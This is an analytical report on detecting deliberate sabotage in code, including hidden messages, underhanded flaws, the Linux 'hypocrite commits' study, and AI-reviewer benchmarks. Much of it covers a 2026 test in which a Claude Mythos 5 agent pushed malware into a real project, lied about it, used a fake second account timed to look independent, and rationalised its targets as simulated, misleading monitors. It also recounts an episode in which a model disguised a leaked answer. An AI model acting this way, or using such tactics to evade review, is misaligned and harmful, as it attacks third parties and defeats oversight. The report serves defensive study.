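Guessing would have given about 50%. Gentle rewriting left most of the messages readable. Aggressive rewriting disrupted the messages hidden in layout and wording, but it also damaged the content of 12% to 24% of summaries, depending on how the message was hidden. In one summary, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. A similar error in a code comment could lead the next programmer to introduce a bug.

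Neither kind of rewriting had much effect on hidden messages carried by the meaning, such as which facts a summary stressed, because a rewriter that preserves meaning also preserves these messages. In code, an agent could hide a message in which functions it writes or which values it chooses for a test. A reviewer is unlikely to notice the message without asking why those choices suit the assignment.

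### Flaws that pass for mistakes

A deliberate flaw is simpler than a hidden message, because it needs no reader to decode it. This function is supposed to report whether a score is high enough:

```python
def matches(score, threshold):
    return not (score < threshold)
```

For ordinary numbers, this gives the same result as `score >= threshold`. But some calculations produce NaN ("not a number"), and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If `score` is NaN, the function therefore reports a match, whereas `score >= threshold` would not. An honest programmer could easily write either version.

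About a third of the entries in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest relied on this behaviour, according to *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016). The contest asks programmers to write short, clear C code that secretly misbehaves. That year's task was a program to help inspectors verify nuclear disarmament. It had to compare radiation measurements from a warhead with a reference and answer yes or no, but also let the country under inspection pass off a fake. Flaws earned more points if the programmer could plausibly call them innocent errors when they were found.

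The judges rejected most of the NaN entries, often because the code divided by a number without checking for zero, which experienced C programmers notice. Other flaws consisted of a single missing character. One entry checked its input for errors, but a missing `&` meant that the warning never reached the code that should have acted on it. Another called `sinf`, which calculates a sine, instead of `isinf`, which tests for infinity.

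Linus Åkesson won with a program of 60-odd lines that used a standard method of comparison. Each file looked correct when read alone, but `float_t` meant an 8-byte number in one file and a 4-byte number in another. When the first file passed its measurements to the second, the second read each number as two. The program therefore examined only half of the measurements and distorted those, so counts of 10 and 1,000 looked much alike. A country could pass the inspection with a fake warhead by leaving a little nuclear material in it and adding something else with a strong signal in the half that the program ignored.

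Craver's comments on the entries suggest that reviewers can look for needless complexity. Some entries were suspicious because they were too elaborate, such as one that copied a simple list into a linked structure for no good reason. Craver told the Christian Science Monitor that fewer than half of the entries would be convincing in a real inspection, and that a program for such a task should not need much more than 100 lines. The judges also preferred flaws that one party could trigger easily but that rarely occurred by accident. A real flaw with both properties deserves more suspicion than one that anybody might run into.

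The contest shows that such flaws are possible, but not how often reviewers miss them. More than 40 motivated programmers chose their own tricks, and the judges knew that every program contained one, whereas a reviewer of ordinary code has no such warning.

### The "hypocrite commits" dispute

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried something similar on Linux's maintainers. Wu and Lu's paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, used the term "hypocrite commits" for changes that seem to improve a program but introduce a security flaw. The university's researchers had already sent Linux hundreds of genuine fixes. For this study, five patches (proposed changes) came from two accounts under false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

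The study drew objections months before most Linux developers reacted to it. Security professionals and academics wrote to the organisers of the conference that had accepted the paper, protesting that the study had experimented on developers, who were human subjects (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*). Wu and Lu (2020) replied in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they wanted to make patch review more secure, and apologised for a misleading abstract.

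In April 2021, more questionable patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones. But the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board soon judged that the new patches seemed to have been sent in good faith. After the 2020 study, developers had good reason to suspect the university, but they could not tell from the poor quality of the new patches whether anyone meant harm.

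The board published its audit in May 2021. Reviewers had examined 435 of the university's contributions, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*. Four of the study's five patches contained vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had rejected all four. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of Linux. The audit also found honest errors, and LWN's news item *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes the university's faulty patches as both intentional and unintentional.

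The rejections are encouraging, but four patches are too few to estimate how often maintainers catch such flaws. Reviewers who miss half of such flaws would still catch four in a row one time in 16. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) concludes that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used projects.

Even an audit of this size depended on knowing who had written which patches. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department confirmed the findings but added that the list had missed one email address, which a visiting student had used to send four patches.

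### What a series of flaws can show

A single flaw rarely proves intent, because honest agents make many mistakes and saboteurs are rare. Suppose that honest agents make a certain security mistake in one change out of 200, and that a saboteur always makes it. The mistake is then 200 times as likely in a saboteur's change as in an honest one. But if only one change in 100,000 is sabotage, a change with the mistake has only about a one in 500 chance of being sabotage. A saboteur who chose a more common mistake would be even harder to identify.

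A series of errors can provide more evidence than a single one. A reviewer can ask who benefits from the errors, how often the author makes such errors, and whether they all favor the same outcome.

The benefit is weak evidence of intent unless it is specific. Almost any security flaw would help some attacker, but few would help only the person who wrote the code. The line in `postmark-mcp` that copied every email to one address obviously benefited whoever controlled that address. An agent may benefit less dramatically, for example if repeated errors in test code all make its own work appear correct.

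The number of security errors in an agent's code is weak evidence of intent unless the agent's usual error rate is known. If an agent normally introduces one security error per 100 changes, six in a batch of 100 would occur by chance about once in 1,700 batches. A company that reviewed 2,000 batches of this size a year should expect to see about one such batch by chance. The errors may also be related. A model can repeat a mistake in every session because it learned it in training, so ten copies of the same mistake may have a single cause.

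The direction of an agent's errors can be the strongest clue that they are deliberate, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a reviewer finds ten errors in an agent's access checks, and all ten let in people who should be kept out. If honest errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be one in 1,024. However, people complain when a program wrongly locks them out and seldom when it wrongly lets them in, so programmers find and fix the first kind of error sooner. If 80% of the remaining honest errors are too permissive, a sample of ten will all be too permissive about 11% of the time. A fair count therefore has to include errors already fixed.

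With an AI agent, a reviewer can also repeat the assignment, which is seldom practical with a person. The reviewer might run the original assignment 50 times, and an altered version 50 times, with one detail changed so that the flaw would no longer benefit the suspected party. If the flaw appears in five runs of each version, it is probably a habit. If it appears in 20 of the original runs and two of the altered ones, an innocent explanation is much harder to believe. The changed detail might still affect the code for an ordinary reason, so the reviewer should try several different changes and compare the results with what the agent did and wrote while it worked.

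## What an agent's conduct and reasoning show about intent

An author's conduct after someone questions a piece of code can be better evidence of intent than the code itself. The best-documented example comes from July 2026, when an AI agent spent about a day and a half trying to get malware into a real project and argued in public with a stranger who objected. Investigators could also read the agent's reasoning and replay its decisions, which nobody can do with a human attacker.

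### The July 2026 pull request

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how well seven models could break into a simulated company network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, and one agent took most of them in a sustained effort.

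The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) traces that effort to a mistake. The agent searched the internet for words related to the exercise and found a repository with a matching name. This led it to a second developer, whose email domain also appeared in a record of the test network's internet lookups. Neither developer had any connection with AISI, but the agent decided that a machine in the test network would automatically install software that one of them maintained, so a backdoor in that software would give the agent access to the machine.

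The software was myNetwork, an open-source network scanner on GitHub. The agent used an account with an invented name to submit a pull request that contained a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, which is malware that fetches and runs more code. If the project's maintainer had accepted the pull request, the malware could have reached anyone working on the project and anyone who later downloaded the installer.

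Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, found the pull request while looking for projects to contribute to and posted a warning that it contained malware. The agent denied this, rewrote the history of its changes, described the malicious code as an accident, and used a second account to vouch for the first. The maintainer eventually rejected the pull request for security reasons, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

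### Five signals and their innocent readings

The pull request contained an addition unrelated to the bug. Honest pull requests often do too, because a programmer fixing one problem notices another nearby. The working fix was no evidence about the rest of the change. A reviewer who sees an unrelated addition can ask the contributor to submit it separately and explain it. This takes an honest contributor a few minutes and makes it harder to hide a payload among legitimate changes. An unrelated addition is weak evidence of harm in general, but an unexplained download in a crash fix is much stronger evidence.

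The hidden code also checked whether it was running in the project's automated tests, and did nothing if it was. Legitimate code often makes such checks, but a bug fix has no obvious reason to download a program onto people's computers but not onto the machine that runs the tests.

After Demir's warning, the agent rewrote its branch's history. Git, the system most programmers use to record changes, lets a contributor replace a branch's published history with a different one. Honest contributors do this to tidy up a series of small steps or to remove a password they included by mistake. The timing doesn't prove an intent to deceive either, since someone who had just learned of an honest mistake would also want to remove it quickly. A better sign is whether the contributor says what they removed, and a reviewer who has kept the old version can check that account against it.

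The agent said the malicious code had been left behind by accident from private testing, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Programmers do leave test code in their changes. Suppose 80% of honest contributors whose leftover code alarmed someone would call it an accident, and 90% of attackers would say the same. The excuse would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, so it should hardly change the reviewer's opinion.

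The agent's later conduct was much more informative about its intent. The Hacker News reports that the pull request went through three payloads, with the second and third each replacing one that someone had called out. An accident might explain the first payload but not two replacements. The agent also wrote, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, "Nothing in my PR downloads or executes anything." That is hard to reconcile with an accident, unless the comment referred only to a cleaned-up version.

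Through the second account, the agent posed as Lena Brandt, a German engineer who had supposedly reviewed the code and found it safe. Support from a stranger is not suspicious in itself, since users sometimes speak up for a fix they want. Reviewers might expect coordinated accounts to reply within moments of each other, so the agent planned a delay. According to a summary of its reasoning, it would post the endorsement "a few minutes after my rebuttal so it reads as independent feedback". It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification.

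A natural-looking delay between comments is weak evidence that two accounts are independent. Reviewers learn more by checking whether the second account was active before the dispute and whether its review contains anything others can verify. A similar problem arises inside a company when one copy of a model approves another copy's change. The approval adds little even if neither copy is deceptive, because both are likely to miss the same things.

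These five signals are not all independent, so multiplying their ratios together would overstate the evidence. Three of them are common reactions to an accusation. An honest contributor might respond to one by cleaning up the branch, apologising for an accident and asking a colleague for support. If each signal were five times as common in harmful pull requests as in harmless ones, multiplying all five ratios would give 3,125. With a base rate of one harmful pull request in 10,000, the chance that this one was harmful would be about 24%. Counting the three reactions as one signal reduces the combined ratio to 125 and the chance to about 1.2%.

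### How running the code settled the argument

The agent's replies almost convinced Demir. He told Reuters, in an interview republished by Carrier Management (2026), that they "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." Two people seemed to disagree with him, and both gave detailed explanations.

SC Media reports that Demir resolved his doubts by running the code in a sandbox and using Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, which confirmed that the code was malicious. Gooding writes in *UK Cyber Test* that Demir tested the code in an isolated container before his first warning, so he may have run it more than once.

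The result of the run was the only part of the dispute that didn't depend on whom to believe. Inactivity would have been much weaker evidence, because the payload was designed to stay inactive in some environments, though evidently not in Demir's container. The isolation also mattered. Gooding notes that the test briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, though the agent did not escape or obtain any passwords or other credentials.

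### What the agent knew

Models such as Mythos 5 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An outsider like Demir cannot see it, but the organisation running the agent usually can. The plan to time the second account's comment is very strong evidence that the agent meant to deceive whoever read the discussion, but it doesn't show whether the agent thought those readers were real. In its notes, the agent called the developers "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, and AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

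In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI by replaying the decision. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the developers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.

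The model then continued for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. They also asked each model direct questions about the same situation, such as whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers counted preparing a further attack as continuing, so not all of these runs ended with an attempt to deliver malware. When they added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Mythos 5 therefore usually obeyed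 a direct order to stop, but did not stop when it had to work out from the facts alone that it should.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

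This gap makes ignorance a poor excuse, because the models had enough information to recognise the harm. It doesn't prove that they were thinking about the harm while they attacked, since a question about harm directs a model's attention to it in a way the task may not. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with attacks contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A monitor that searched the reasoning for signs of guilty knowledge would have found nothing in the rest, which made up at least 43% of each model's attacks.

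When the models did consider harm, they often explained it away. In one run, Mythos 5 was planning to put hidden instructions in a public discussion when it noticed that a real user was taking part. It noted that it should be careful, then decided that the discussion was "presumably staged".

Reasoning can also show why an agent did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, in which a model could try to solve a challenge by attacking an uninvolved third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malware in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's main stated reason for not attacking was that the attack faced practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5's was that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore be more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack if the obstacles disappeared.

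### Reasons that favoured the task

When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, the answers often contained bad arguments that he or she was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. Five of them are:

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Frequency in answers | Why it is invalid |
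|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many human programmers use Claude |
| The test network had looked up common internet services | 86% | The lookups had no particular connection with the maintainer |
| The exercise had to be solvable | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution |
| The project matched the exercise's theme | 21% | The agent had found the project by searching for that theme |
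| The date was 2026 | 12% | It really was 2026 |

The first argument misapplies likelihood ratios. A real maintainer who uses Claude would probably have such a file, and so would a simulated one designed to look like that person. Because the file is about equally likely in both cases, it doesn't show whether the maintainer is real.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, in which a model's reading of the evidence is biased towards the conclusion that lets it continue its task. They note that every invalid argument they saw supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the maintainer was real, so a model that gave the right answer had plenty of valid arguments and less need for bad ones. To test this properly, the researchers would also need cases in which the maintainer was simulated.

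The way Mythos 5's answers changed during an attack is better evidence, because they moved in the opposite direction from most of the new information about the maintainer. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it more often answered that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more invalid reasons. The researchers had Opus 5 judge whether anything Mythos 5 had seen since the start of the run linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 judged that the new information counted against a link in 18 runs, made no difference in six, and favoured a link in only one.

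Anthropic found similar behaviour in a separate incident, one of four it assessed in September 2026 in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed individual results from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to treat the results as evidence of a real system.

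Because the copies and the results were the same, the missing context must explain the difference. That context included hours of work towards a goal, which fits motivated reasoning, but also a false statement in the prompt that the model had no internet access. An honest reader might have trusted that statement and misread later evidence because of it, so the experiment can't show how much of the error came from the desire to finish the task.

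### How false reasons mislead a monitor

If an agent's private reasoning contradicts what it tells people, a monitor that reads both can catch the lie. The July agent's plan for its second account is an example. Motivated reasoning is harder to catch because the reasoning matches the action.

Suppose an agent misreads the evidence, concludes that a real maintainer is a character in an exercise, and is about to send that maintainer malware. If a monitor reads the agent's reasoning and accepts that the maintainer isn't real, it will conclude that nobody can get hurt. The plan follows logically from the premise, and the agent shows no sign of trying to mislead anyone, so the monitor has to examine the evidence for itself to find the error.

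Anthropic found that a model's reasoning could mislead the company's own monitors. It tested new monitors that review this reasoning after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents in the test. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

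The same mistake can happen outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, even though this was real use. A monitor that excused anything an agent did while believing it was in a simulation could excuse real damage.

One remedy is to treat the agent's reasons as claims that need checking. The monitor can identify the premise that would make an action harmless, then look for support in files, logs and tool results. It can also judge the action twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without. If the action seems harmless only with the reasoning, a person should review it. In some of these cases the agent will in fact be working in a simulation, so whoever runs the agent should tell the monitor directly which systems are simulated, so that it doesn't have to rely on the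 agent's claim.

### Where Anthropic and AISI differ

AISI and Anthropic worked together on the July incident but published separate assessments on 23 October 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Those nine runs and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol make up the 10 that AISI reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

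XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why newer models behave better. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognise tests. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malware in 0.3% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

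In its September assessment of the other incidents, Anthropic favoured training as an explanation. It found that biased reasoning had generally decreased across its released models, and that additional alignment training reduced it further on a separate test. But it found no single cause of the bias. Its newer models also did worse in its re-creation of a hacking test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still were about 30% of the time. AISI found much lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which shows that the rates depend strongly on the scenario.

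The investigations also seem to differ on what it takes to stop Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident, moderate hints that the internet was real made little difference, but the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. In AISI's replays, it continued even when the summary stated that the attack would affect real people. These results may be compatible, because a sentence in a summary is easier to dismiss than direct evidence. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on an agent to stop once it has the facts.

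Anthropic also became less willing to trust a model's account of itself. In July it had suggested that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September it thought this explanation had put too much weight on what Claude said it believed. One reason for caution was that Mythos 5 more readily admitted possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its knowledge of the incident was presumably the same either way, so at least some of its answers depended on who it thought would see them.

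### Evidence from activations

Researchers can examine a model's activations for signs of intent that it doesn't put into words. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes and produces text. Researchers have linked some patterns in them, called features, to particular ideas, such as malware or avoiding suspicion. Some tools also turn activations into short written descriptions.

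*Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises an episode from Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, in which the model cleaned up after itself during a task. Features associated with backdoors, malware and strategic manipulation were active, and a tool described the activity as "cleanup to avoid detection." Legitimate programs also clean up, for instance by deleting temporary files, so a reviewer who saw only the commands might not be able to tell why the model ran them. The activations make concealment the more likely explanation.

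In the other episode, the model accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to have because its database query was too broad. It submitted the leaked value, but gave a wider margin of error than it needed so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight." Features for rationalising theft, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active. Here the concealment made the answer look more ordinary, and someone who checked only the answer would have seen a good estimate with a reasonable margin of error.

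These readings are some evidence of intent, but it is hard to say how strong. A feature for malware might be active when a model writes malware, searches for it or reads about it, and an agent in a hacking exercise may do all three. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would have to measure how often the same features are active during honest cleanup and honest estimates, and two episodes are not enough for that. The written descriptions of the features may also be wrong.

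For the PyPI incident, Anthropic rated the activations as weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements may have been inconsistent with the model's internal state, or more confident than that state justified. Activations could help an AI company decide which runs to investigate, but they are not yet strong enough evidence to establish intent on their own. An open-source maintainer who receives a pull request has no access to them.

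### Was the agent scheming?

Scheming requires a hidden aim that the agent's overseers would reject, but the July agent was trying to solve the challenge that AISI had given it. The instructions partly explain the route it took. Gooding notes that in the two most serious runs, the prompt wrongly described the intended way into the network as off limits. No one had told the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden, either. But the instructions can't fully explain this behavior, because AISI found that agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

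Even if we describe planting malware in a stranger's project as an aim in its own right, which AISI would certainly have rejected, the agent would also have to have hidden that aim from AISI. The people it is known to have deceived were the maintainer, Demir and others on GitHub, and its plans were in reasoning that AISI could read. It sent traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around GitHub's restrictions, and that traffic set off AISI's alarm. Some agents also left accounts and instructions online that agents in other runs used, but they were all working on the same challenge.

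The July case is therefore clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but not of scheming. In the four incidents it assessed in September, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The two Mythos Preview episodes did much less damage but come closer to scheming in one respect, because the model seems to have hidden its conduct from the people who would judge its work. Even so, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to solve a user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

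This judgement could change if Mythos 5 did not believe that its targets were simulated and wrote that they were only because someone might read its reasoning. The agent would then have been hiding its conduct from its overseers. The activations and the change in its answers when it thought nobody outside would see them weakly support this idea. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias more likely came from a drive to complete assigned tasks. They acknowledge that this is hard to establish, partly because most of their evidence is what the models wrote.

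An agent that conceals things only to finish its work will probably do so mostly when the task is very hard or the instructions rule out every permitted solution. An agent with a hidden aim of its own might do it on easy tasks too. To tell the two apart, whoever runs the agent can repeat the task with a permitted solution that is easy to find. If the concealment disappears, pressure to complete the task is the more likely cause. If it continues, investigators should look for something else the agent stood to gain.

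## How well people and language models judge suspicious code

Most reviewers cannot see an agent's reasoning or activations, so they have to judge the code itself. They need to work out what difficult code does and decide whether its difficulty was meant to hide something, and they can manage either without the other. The line that stole email through `postmark-mcp` was easy to read but hard to recognise as theft. JFrog's analysts judged Univer's obfuscated package harmless without having to follow its code.

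### Working out what the code does

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compares seven language models with 50 computer science students, whose answers came from an earlier experiment. In each task, the model or student had to give the exact output of a function of fewer than 15 lines for a given input. Each of the 20 functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript, came in five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with control-flow flattening, and one with both flattening and meaningless names. With misleading names, `total` might become `count_items`, and a reader who trusted the new name would answer 3 for any list of three prices.

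| Version | Students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5% | 63.8% | 45.0% | 12.4% |
| Meaningless names | 38.7% | 64.2% | 44.0% | 13.2% |
| Misleading names | 38.0% | 51.8% | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Flattened | 34.1% | 57.0% | 37.6% | 10.8% |
| Flattened, meaningless names | 31.1% | 56.2% | 33.0% | 11.4% |

The four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, tended to fail on the same tasks as the students. The task-by-task correlation between each model's accuracy and the students' was between 0.30 and 0.47, where 1 would mean that the tasks had exactly the same order of difficulty for both. For the other three models, it was close to zero. A reasoning model is therefore a less independent check on a human reviewer than its accuracy suggests, because the two are more likely to fail on the same code.

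Misleading names lowered the best model's accuracy by 12 percentage points but the students' by only 2.5. The most experienced students improved, from 40.5% on the original code to 55.6% with misleading names, and no model showed a comparable gain. The reported percentages work out to 17 right answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, so chance could easily explain the improvement, though Le and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on names and more on structure.

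In a larger test without people, the models were least accurate on the functions where they wrote the most reasoning. Accuracy was 20% to 28% on the third of tasks with the longest reasoning, and 43% to 54% on the third with the shortest. Unusually long reasoning could therefore be a sign that a monitor has misread the code.

The accuracy figures are out of date. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and came out between 2023 and 2025. Each score is also an average over 21 prompts, some of which left the model little room to reason. Current models would do much better on functions this short, and professional programmers might do better than students.

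### Relying on names

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) looked at how models reach their answers. In one example, a program calculates the number of ways to choose two items from three. When the function was called `binomialCoefficient`, the model recognised the formula and answered 3 without following the loop. After obfuscation, it traced the code step by step and again answered 3.

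The shortcut works when the name is accurate, but a monitor can't assume that, because whoever wrote the code also chose the names. Rong and colleagues measured how much models depend on names by asking them true-or-false questions about the output of Java programs. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 76.5% correctly for the original code and 64.0% on average across four kinds of obfuscation. When only the names changed, it answered 40.2% correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. On a second set, changing the names lowered accuracy only from 83.1% to 74.5%, so the dependence varies with the kind of program.

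Their remedy, CodeSteer, first uses ordinary program analysis to find the statements that both depend on the input and affect the output. It then adjusts the model's attention, the set of weights that determines how much each token (a word or piece of a word) influences the next one the model writes. The new weight of token k is proportional to

a(k) × (p(k) + ε)^β

where a(k) is the original weight, p(k) is the token's relevance according to the analysis, β sets the strength of the adjustment, and ε is a small number that stops any weight from falling to zero. If β is 1 and ε is negligible, a token with three times the relevance of another gains threefold on it. The method adjusts about a quarter of the model's attention heads in its later layers, and needs no retraining.

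With steering, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 77.4% of the questions about obfuscated code in the first set of problems, slightly more than for the original code. When only the names had changed, steering raised its accuracy from 40.2% to 78.3%. Across four models and both sets of problems, steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the accuracy lost to obfuscation. Simply prompting Qwen2.5-7B to concentrate on the same statements raised its accuracy only to 73.0%.

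The benefit for real software is less certain. On programs of 300 to 600 lines, obfuscation lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 33.9% and steering raised it to 35.8%, but the analysis tool could process only 152 of the 820 programs. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Such a company could instead have the model review each change twice, once as written and once with neutral names and no comments. If the two verdicts differ, the names or comments influenced at least one of them.

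Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models and found that obfuscation can lower or raise a model's rate of detecting security flaws (*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*).

### Finding planted backdoors

The BinaryAudit test shows that understanding a function is not enough to judge it. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, added backdoors to real network software, including a web server and an SSH server. They gave AI agents the compiled programs without the source code, along with tools for translating machine code into a more readable form. For most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so it could not succeed just by guessing "yes". Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 49% of tasks and Gemini 3 Pro on 44%. On clean programs, the models reported nonexistent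 problems 28% of the time.

One of the backdoors was in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses to computers. Seven added lines took the text in a certain field of a network message and ran it as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran a command. It then concluded this was probably dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts, and moved on without checking where the command came from.

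Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It reported that one server would run any command a user typed in place of a time limit, but the source code converts that setting to a number and never runs it.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the test's results page, highlights two models for their balance of detection and false positives. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a false positive rate of 17%. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false positives at its highest reasoning setting, but only 9% without that setting. The test has 33 tasks, and only some use clean programs, so a rate of 0% is weak evidence that false positives are rare. A model that wrongly flags one clean program in 20 would have about a 60% chance of flagging none out of ten.

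### Recognising malicious packages

Models do much better on source code from package registries. For *CASHEWS*, Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,884 files from npm packages published between January 2025 and July 2026, half of them malicious. They asked three models to rate each file from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malware) and counted a score of 0.5 or more as an alarm. They counted a file as harmless if it was too long for the model to read. The table shows their results alongside the two from BinaryAudit. "Large" files have more than 25,000 tokens, or roughly 100 kilobytes.

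| Test | Model | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in compiled programs | GPT-5.2 Codex, highest setting | 46% | 0% |
| Backdoors in compiled programs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| All npm files | GPT-5 nano | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| All npm files | GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| All npm files | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Large npm files | GPT-5 nano | 63.3% | 1.2% |
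| Large npm files | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| Large npm files | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.7% | 0.0% |

A rate of 0.0% for all files means at most one false alarm among 2,442 harmless files. This result is much stronger than the 0% in BinaryAudit, though the true rate could still be about 0.2%.

The models did worse on large files partly because they could not read roughly 30% of these files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues wrote a program that decodes obfuscated parts, picks out the code most relevant to an attack and shortens the rest. With this program, GPT-5.6 Luna caught 80.7% of the large malicious files and still raised no false alarms.

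The npm task was easier than BinaryAudit because the models had source code and did not have to locate anything. Many malicious packages also exist only to attack, whereas each backdoor in BinaryAudit was a few lines planted in a large, useful program. People had already recognised every malicious file in the npm collection, so the detection rates leave out attacks that nobody has noticed. An agent's sabotage of a working project would probably look more like a planted backdoor than a typical malicious package.

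Neither test included the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and the July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash are recent but cheap, so the best current models may well do better. The tests also didn't measure how well people do on the same material. Grabowski and colleagues thought a skilled analyst could spot their backdoors relatively easily, but gave no figures for human performance.

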